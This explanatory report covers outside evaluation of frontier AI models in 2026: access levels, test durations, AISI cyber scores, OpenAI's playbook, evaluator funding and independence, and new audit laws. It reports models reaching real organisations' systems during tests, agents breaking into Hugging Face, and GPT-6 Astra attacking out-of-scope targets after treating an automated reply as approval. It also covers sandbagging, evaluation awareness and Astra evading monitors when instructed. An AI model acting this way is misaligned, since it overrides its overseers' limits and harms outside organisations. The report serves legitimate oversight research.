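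The developer also decides how much of the model to open up. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access:

- With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and lets testers train it further on their own data.
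- With white-box access, testers can inspect and change everything inside the model.

Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Deeper access makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but a careless or dishonest evaluator could then leak more. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information they need.

Black-box access can still include special versions of a model. For GPT-5, OpenAI let testers in biology and cybersecurity use the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its reasoning. Testers need a version without safeguards because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it.

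Outside evaluators often have little time. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose an evaluator needs two days to get a model running in its harness, two days to run the tests and one to read the records, which fills a working week. If it discovers on the last day that a faulty tool made the model fail a third of the tasks, it must either publish a score it knows is too low or publish none. With 20 days, it could repair the tool, repeat the tests and write new ones to investigate anything odd. During a longer test, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version it releases differs from the one the evaluator tested.

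Outsiders sometimes check the developer's own tests instead of running new ones. OpenAI arranged such a review for gpt-oss, models it released in 2025 for anyone to download. It wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Few outsiders have the equipment to try this, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outside assessors to spend several weeks critiquing its methods and results. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. This kind of review can expose a weak argument, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

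The system card usually comes out on launch day, but the evaluator's own report may come later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its main findings about the model's behaviour on 28 September, according to its list of posts. By then, some customers had been using Astra for more than three weeks.

### What evaluators received and published in 2026

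| Evaluator | Models | What it received | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and others | Pre-release versions of both Astra models, without their cyber safeguards | Its own reports, with scores |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Kimi K3 | Not stated | A preliminary assessment, jointly with AISI |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | The models and their reasoning | An evaluation of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI cites, and results on Astra |
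| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | Its own report, after OpenAI's review |

AISI publishes the most detail of the four. It has 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on the expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Even if all 95 tasks had counted towards these figures, the standard error would be about 4.6 points. The gap between the top two models is only 2.8 points, so the figures don't show which of the two is better. AISI also runs longer simulations of an attack on a company's network, and GPT-5.5 finished one with 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts.

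By December the two Astra models had beaten AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI disclosed that a setup error had started the models further inside the network than it intended, so the result is weak evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

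OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The difference is relevant to customers, who can't use the version AISI tested. But AISI needed a version without safeguards to find out what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed.

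The security firm Irregular also published its own assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also calls the network in Zero Energy hardened, but the two evaluators built different targets and AISI's models had a head start, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

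CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, is part of NIST. The two institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. AISI's list of posts for 2026 includes one joint assessment, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. The list has no joint pre-release report on an American model for that year, although OpenAI says it works with both institutes.

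In 2025 OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such a statement can warn an evaluator that it has missed something without revealing the internal results, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word for it.

### OpenAI's playbook

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a test can support. It argues that an evaluator should state which claim a test supports and choose a harness that suits that claim.

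| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible one, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | The budget and effort, and why the setup is realistic |
| Safeguard: the protections withstand an attack | One that supports the strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | Which safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried |
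| Comparison: one model outperforms another | One shared harness, or a fixed set, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared settings and their known limitations |

AISI's simulated cyberattacks show why claims about a model's capabilities need tests with a large token budget. Giving models ten times as many tokens improved their performance by up to 59%. If that is a relative gain, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack on the smaller budget would complete up to about 16 on the larger one. OpenAI says evaluators should call such a result a lower bound, because performance hadn't levelled off at the larger budget.

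The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step attack in 20% of attempts, so an attacker would need five attempts on average. At a hypothetical price of $100 per attempt, a success would cost $500. That is little money to a criminal group, even though a 20% success rate may sound low.

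In OpenAI's example of a safeguard test, AISI's experts found a single jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that made OpenAI's own model comply with all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them. A test with simpler prompts could have missed it and left readers too confident in the protections. OpenAI cites METR's time horizon as a test standardised enough for comparisons.

OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because many customers will use the models this way, and an evaluator with a poor harness could wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe. A stronger harness also usually makes safety test results look worse for the developer, so OpenAI isn't simply asking for a flattering score.

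But the request also gives the company under test a say in how outsiders test it. OpenAI knows which tasks Codex handles well, and it sends evaluators its own advice on getting the best performance. An evaluator with only a week may not have time to build another harness, and would then run only the minimum OpenAI asked for. The risk is greater in comparisons, because the playbook suggests Codex as a possible shared harness, and a rival's model may do worse in software that OpenAI develops around its own models. Codex is open source, so outsiders can at least inspect it. An evaluator could protect itself by also running its own harness and publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

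### Checks on whether a result is valid

OpenAI wants evaluators to report how they checked for five problems, whatever harness they use. Three of them (reward hacking, contamination and broken tasks) already appeared in the SWE-bench and METR cases. The other two are refusals, which can make a model look less able than it is, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. It gave the model information suggesting that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove the ability being tested. GPT-5.5 still answered 100% of the questions correctly on two versions of the test and 99.6% on another.

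Apollo then read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs, in 52% of the samples from the sandbagging test, that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). The share was 0% in the counterfactual samples used for comparison, so the scenario itself had apparently prompted the suspicion. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it had no tendency to sandbag or because it recognised a test of honesty, and the scores alone don't show which.

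This check works only if a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. METR and Apollo have had access to the reasoning of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch summary for GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being detected. OpenAI got this result mostly by instructing Astra to hide, so it doesn't show that Astra hides sandbagging unprompted. Still, an evaluator can be less reassured by finding nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's.

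The playbook doesn't settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, or for what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI acknowledges this large gap in a footnote. A harness that lets a model work for longer may also change the kinds of misbehaviour that appear.

### What the reports leave out

Two studies from 2025 compared published reports with checklists of what a reader needs to know. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk that McCaslin and Righetti had helped write. It examined three of the most detailed reports from that spring, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

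For 16 of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, but only eight were met in full by any report. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation completely and stating what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong. Individual tests met a much smaller share of the criteria than the reports did together. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even partly.

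OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, using a version where the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version, where the model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an increase that someone reading only OpenAI's report would have missed. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends the harder version, but it published that recommendation after OpenAI's report and had slightly changed the questions.

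*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators on nine kinds of information about the tests and their circumstances, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). Reports usually explained what the evaluators had tested, scoring 1.25 on average. Only seven described the evaluators' access or resources, and the average score was 0.35. Only three gave any details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide human baselines.

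All three of those reports came from two developers, Cohere and Google. None of the seven reports by AISI, METR and Apollo scored a point for this kind of disclosure, although an outside evaluator's value depends largely on its independence. METR has since become more open, for example by describing OpenAI's review of the Sol report.

Both studies measured only what the reports disclosed, and a badly documented test can still be a good one. The samples are also small, and all the reports predate the playbook. Guidance since then asks for more disclosure. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to disclose their methods, settings, margins of error and relationship with the developer. It also tells them to withhold anything that would help an attacker, and suggests sharing sensitive details privately with the developer and trusted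 governments. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak, but it doesn't justify omitting the number of days the evaluator had.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Cyber evaluations give a model the means to attack, so a mistake in the setup can endanger people outside the test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during such evaluations. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three cases in which the models reached the internet from test environments run by a third party. Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments and paused the evaluations while it introduced more safeguards.

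AISI had an incident of its own in the same month. It reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge with several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards disabled. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI says that the attempts failed, that it knows of no harm, and that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

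AISI's rate of 8% and Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 measure different things. Anthropic counted cases where a model got into a real system, across all its cyber evaluations, while AISI counted every attempt, including failures, in a small number of runs where the models could reach the internet.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and nobody noticed it for much of that time. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI has since tightened its rules for internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop an agent while it is acting, according to SecurityBrief UK. It also wants test designs that stay safe even if a model tries to exceed its limits. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

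These incidents complicate the case for deeper access. To measure what models can do, evaluators need versions without safeguards, which are also the most dangerous to run on a badly configured system. Each outside evaluator adds another system to secure. Testing in-house wouldn't remove the danger, however. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, also in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's internal evaluations and into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

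### AISI's finding on GPT-6 Astra

AISI next studied this kind of behaviour in a simulation. Before Astra's release, AISI gave the model a security test and watched whether it would attack software outside the permitted scope. The safeguards that normally block such activity were off. Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

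These percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs each. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the gap between Astra and Sol is about three times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state explicitly which parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an out-of-scope attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

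The result is hard to interpret. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation. The 29.2% also counts completed attacks, so part of the rise could reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. But skill can't explain why Astra continued after AISI had made the limits explicit. AISI concluded that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, according to Help Net Security.

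OpenAI's launch summary, by contrast, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". As evidence, OpenAI cites its own alignment tests and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The summary doesn't mention AISI's test, though it reports some other bad news, including the decline in how much Astra's reasoning reveals.

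The finding does seem to appear in the much longer system card. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's account of the launch, includes among the third-party results AISI's observation that Astra sometimes pursued out-of-scope actions even when the scope was explicit. It also includes a mixed result from Apollo, which found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the favourable paragraph from the summary but adds a sentence about the limits of the alignment tests. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of those limits and noted that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

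OpenAI's claim and AISI's finding can both be true. For example, Sol might overstep its limits in 2 of every 1,000 ordinary coding tasks and Astra in 1, while in a difficult security task with no safeguards the rates are 6% for Sol and 29% for Astra. Astra would then be safer for most programmers but more dangerous in the situation AISI tested. OpenAI's summary gives only the comparison that favours Astra. The other comparison is in the long system card and in AISI's own report, published 25 days later.

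## Who pays outside evaluators, and the rules on their independence

AISI, which published the finding on Astra that OpenAI's launch summary left out, is a government institute. Most other outside evaluators are funded by grants, donations, investment or fees, and some of that money comes from the developers they test.

### Grants, credits and free access

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outsiders to write new tests, because demand for good safety tests was growing faster than the supply. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* invited three kinds of proposal:

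- tests for the danger levels in Anthropic's own safety policy, covering hacking, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous action, manipulation and deception;
- broader tests of ability and safety, including tens of thousands of science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students;
- tools and methods, such as software that lets experts who can't code write tests, and trials in which thousands of people do a task with or without a model's help.

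Anthropic offered applicants direct contact with its specialists and funding suited to each project's stage, but did not name amounts. It also listed ten principles of a good test. A test should be hard, cheap to run and absent from training data, and preferably have at least 1,000 tasks. Experts should write or review the questions, and the model's score should be compared with theirs. Anthropic advised applicants to write no more than five questions at first and to read the model's answers before writing the rest.

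According to the last principle, a high score on a safety test should convince experts that a major incident could happen. Anthropic admitted that this had seldom worked. When a model scored highly, experts usually decided that a high score on that version of the test wasn't enough to worry them. They may have been right each time, but a developer that raises the threshold whenever a model reaches it will never have to act on a result. An outsider could prevent this by publishing the threshold before the test.

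Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a list of the tests it paid for under the programme, so readers of later system cards can't tell which outside tests it funded.

Developers also help evaluators by letting them use models for free. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats a statement from METR's website that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given METR non-public access and computing credits in its early days. METR still doesn't pay for all the computing it uses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR discloses that this and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Free use can be worth more than a grant, since ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra would have cost about $358,500 at list prices.

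### Who funds the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations, of which about 166 came from outsiders, or roughly two for each system card. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and in some cases a developer funds an organisation that helps evaluate its models.

A small group of foundations, companies and governments funds the outside evaluators. The study found that this funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if evaluators looking for money in the same places shared funders only by chance. Several outside results in a system card may therefore depend on one sponsor, and a large funder that changed its priorities could weaken several evaluators at once. The study could map only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed others.

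Outside evaluators have raised more money since the spring of 2026. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Vals AI, a company that tests models on the work of particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Both organisations are still far smaller than the developers. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI has about 30.

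### Influence without falsified results

No outside evaluator is known to have falsified a score for a developer. But a sponsor can influence which tests exist, how long they last and how the reports are written, even if every published number is correct.

Funders' influence over which topics get tested is the hardest kind to see, because nobody publishes a list of the tests that went unfunded. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that outside evaluation has come to focus on catastrophic risks at the expense of everyday ones, such as unreliable systems and effects on work. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion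 in damage. However, people other than developers also think catastrophic risks should be studied first, and the size of a possible disaster is a good reason to do so.

Developers don't always want a reassuring result. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they have turned "somewhat scary" findings to their advantage by choosing who gets access and what goes into a system card. A model that alarms its testers also looks powerful to customers and investors. This is an interpretation of the developers' motives and would be difficult to prove.

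The evidence on time limits is much stronger. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days, according to NPR. The standard SecureBio follows says evaluators often need at least 20. A narrower test may miss a problem, though nobody has shown that this one did.

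Evaluators themselves have provided the best evidence of softened wording. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes how a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew into three visits totalling six days. OpenAI supplied more complete records only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

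METR and Redwood stand by their findings and say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also say they worried that the report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it. An evaluator can have this worry even if it takes no money, and METR says OpenAI didn't pay it for the work. The public can't tell how much the tone changed without seeing the earlier drafts.

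It is harder to show that evaluators hold back criticism because they fear losing access. Developers can refuse access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026, but this doesn't show that Anthropic was punishing AISI for an earlier report.

A dispute at OpenAI that autumn is also unresolved. The company fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC). If he is right, evaluators may lose a source of information even when their formal access stays the same.

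Personal and business ties are common in such a small field. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and has disclosed that people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers have probably overlapped with those of people in the industry. A ban on all such ties would therefore exclude many qualified evaluators.

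In other industries, reviewers have had an incentive to favour the companies that chose and paid them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research which found that such incentives in financial auditing systematically favour management. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that couldn't get a top rating for their securities from one agency went to another.

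Hiring several auditors and publishing only the best report distorts the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault and each auditor has a 30% chance of missing it. If the developer hires three auditors whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gives it a clean report to publish is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Arena's best-of-27 problem arose the same way, except that the selection was among model variants instead of auditors.

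The evidence that money itself changes results is much weaker for AI evaluators. OpenAI's contract delayed disclosure of its funding for FrontierMath, but nobody has shown that the funding changed any scores, or that Arena's revenue has changed its rankings.

### Minimum conditions and disclosure

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, called AEF-1. They cover model access, recusal and payments that depend on the outcome, according to Dave and colleagues. Under the standard, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. Evaluators that adopt the standard also answer a list of questions about the test and their conflicts of interest. The public learned from SecureBio's answers that the evaluator had only four days with Astra.

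The case also shows the limits of a voluntary standard. Disclosure gives readers reason to trust a test less, but it doesn't give the evaluator more time. SecureBio could have refused OpenAI's terms, but OpenAI could then have launched the model without SecureBio's test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power".

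Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, which would put similar information, including the evaluator's identity and resources, in the developer's report. This would help system card readers who never look for the evaluator's disclosure.

### A pooled fund

A common fund would let developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend $19–100 billion, this comes to about $10–50 million each, close to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, pick and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

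An evaluator that criticised one developer could then still get work from the fund. But the formula works poorly for a developer that rents most of its computers, which has little capital spending of its own. The fund would also still depend on developers' goodwill, because they could leave it. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, bring together the first members and provide the first money.

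Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory. Their main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and collects fees that those companies must pay by law. An AI fund would work in a similar way:

1. A public body approves the fund's budget, and companies pay in advance on a sliding scale.
2. A separate body decides which evaluators are qualified for which kind of work.
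3. The fund's administrator assigns one of them and pays it for reaching milestones, whatever it concludes.
4. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto these.

Without the legal duty, a body funded through a trust can still depend on the company choosing to add money. Meta voluntarily set up a $130 million trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms. Meta can't take the money back, but the board needs top-ups from Meta to continue.

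Pooled funding wouldn't have given SecureBio more time with Astra, because OpenAI would still have controlled the model. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a neutral authority settle disputes over access, and that evaluators be able to issue a finding of insufficient evidence so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. Kalkar and Chowdhury both work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could gain from such a fund, though that doesn't weaken the comparison with accounting.

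### Public money

The general economic argument for public funding is that a good test benefits many people who never pay for it. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) treat a benchmark's validity as something a producer must keep paying to maintain, because old questions stop separating the best models. The best investment I for society maximises V(B) − C(I), where V is the value of validity B and C is the cost. A private producer receives only a fraction α of the value, so it maximises αV(B) − C(I) and invests less.

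The shortfall can be large. If spending I million dollars on a test produces benefits of 4√I million dollars, society gains most when the producer spends $4 million, because each dollar beyond that adds less than a dollar of benefit. A producer that receives half of the benefit does best by spending only $1 million. Esposito and Zhang also expect costs to rise as models improve, because fewer experts will be able to write questions that are hard enough. They call for sustained public or quasi-public investment, with independent governance.

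Governments can write tests themselves, work with contractors, give grants to outsiders or use tests by AI developers. Thurnherr and colleagues consider these options and propose nine criteria for deciding who should develop which evaluation.

However, public money brings political pressure, which can keep a government institute from publishing even if it is independent of developers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government carried out an executive order.

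Public bodies may also depend on private donors. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, describes a $200,000 grant that pays the non-profit Apart Research to run manipulation tests for the European Union's AI Office.

More funding of any kind won't get outside evaluators access to models. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has warned that growing security requirements will make that access even harder to get.

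### Protection for uninvited testers

Another way to reduce dependence on developers is to protect people who test products without an invitation. A researcher who tries to get around a chatbot's safeguards may break the terms of service and lose their account or be sued. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "targeted safe harbors", legal protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. Without these conditions, the protections could also cover an attacker who claimed to be doing research, or leave victims with nobody to hold liable.

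A safe harbour would let a critic publish without the developer's approval, but it would mainly help with products that anyone can use. It wouldn't let outsiders test a model before launch, remove its safeguards or read its private reasoning.

### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell a reader how far to trust an audit.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
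|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

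With a common scale, a developer couldn't present a week of prompting and a long investigation of its internal systems as the same kind of "independent evaluation". The scale wouldn't by itself change who pays, and *Frontier AI Auditing* separately calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, so the proposal partly reflects what evaluators want for themselves.

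### What the rules require

Few of the rules in force by late 2026 obliged a developer to do anything.

| Rule | Status | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In force, voluntary to sign | Signatories have independent outsiders evaluate models in certain cases | Enforcement powers due August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year | Audits from 2028 |
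| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Evaluators that want state designation prove their expertise, independence and methods | Designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors register with the state | Registration by 2029 |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Companies work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None given |

In the European Union, signing the code is optional, but according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Koivula and Tlaie note that the code specifies when it requires this.

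The Illinois law is binding, and it requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Unlike the tests described so far, the law's audits check whether the developer has complied with the law, so a company might pass without an outsider having run a new test on its models. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, although the developer still hires them. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required third-party evaluations, which is fair for tests of models but leaves out the Illinois audits.

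In California, SB 813 lets evaluators apply for a state designation as independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator or auditor. Anthropic supported both bills in August 2026, and OpenAI endorsed them the day the governor signed them, according to CNBC. Their support committed the two companies to little, because the laws put their duties on evaluators. But a later law requiring audits could use the designation and the register to determine who is qualified.

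Connecticut's HB 5222, enacted in May 2026, sets up a pilot with up to five approved review organisations. A company that passes their review can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for review, but also to seek out the most lenient reviewer.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would be much stricter. It would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. OpenAI's head of global affairs told one of the sponsors that the company supports this provision. An earlier federal draft would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct, and override some state AI laws. Neither proposal had become law by November.

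The White House accord is the least demanding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document, which President Trump calls "morally binding". One of its four safety measures is working with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the document has no rules on how the reviews should work.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same commitment. METR had already tried this on a small scale in March, when one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

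Giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have could solve some of the problems with short external tests. An evaluator inside the company can ask staff about an odd result, examine the safeguards on models that the public never uses, and stay long enough to check whether a fix works. But the evaluator also learns more trade secrets, which gives the developer more reason to control what the evaluator publishes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under its proposal, the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

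Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

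In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, outside evaluators called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Both companies made some progress that autumn. Anthropic, which had already let METR staff work inside the company, began talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. At OpenAI, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the company's system for detecting misbehaving agents. METR published their report, which described several weaknesses they found, on 22 October. OpenAI also said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

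Anthropic directly pays its first embedded partner, the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, provides the evaluators. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and neither firm's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest, according to NPR. METR and other non-profits plan to use their own money for trials at Anthropic.

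Anthropic's terms also depend on the evaluator. The company says organisations it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. If Faculty, which Anthropic pays, counts as a new firm, Anthropic has the right to approve its reports.

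## The GPT-6 Astra launch: outside benchmarks as product claims

A developer alone decides what goes on its product page, even if outside evaluators win more control over their own reports. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned". The announcement includes a 40-row table of results on subjects from office work to hacking. It compares Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three of Anthropic's Claude models (Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

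### The 40 rows

Thirteen of the 40 rows show only OpenAI's own models. Astra beats every rival shown in 21 of the other 27, ties for first in one and trails in five. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences smaller than 3 percentage points, and six of the 21 leads are that small. OpenAI also built the tests behind at least 12 of the 40 rows, including most of the rows on alignment.

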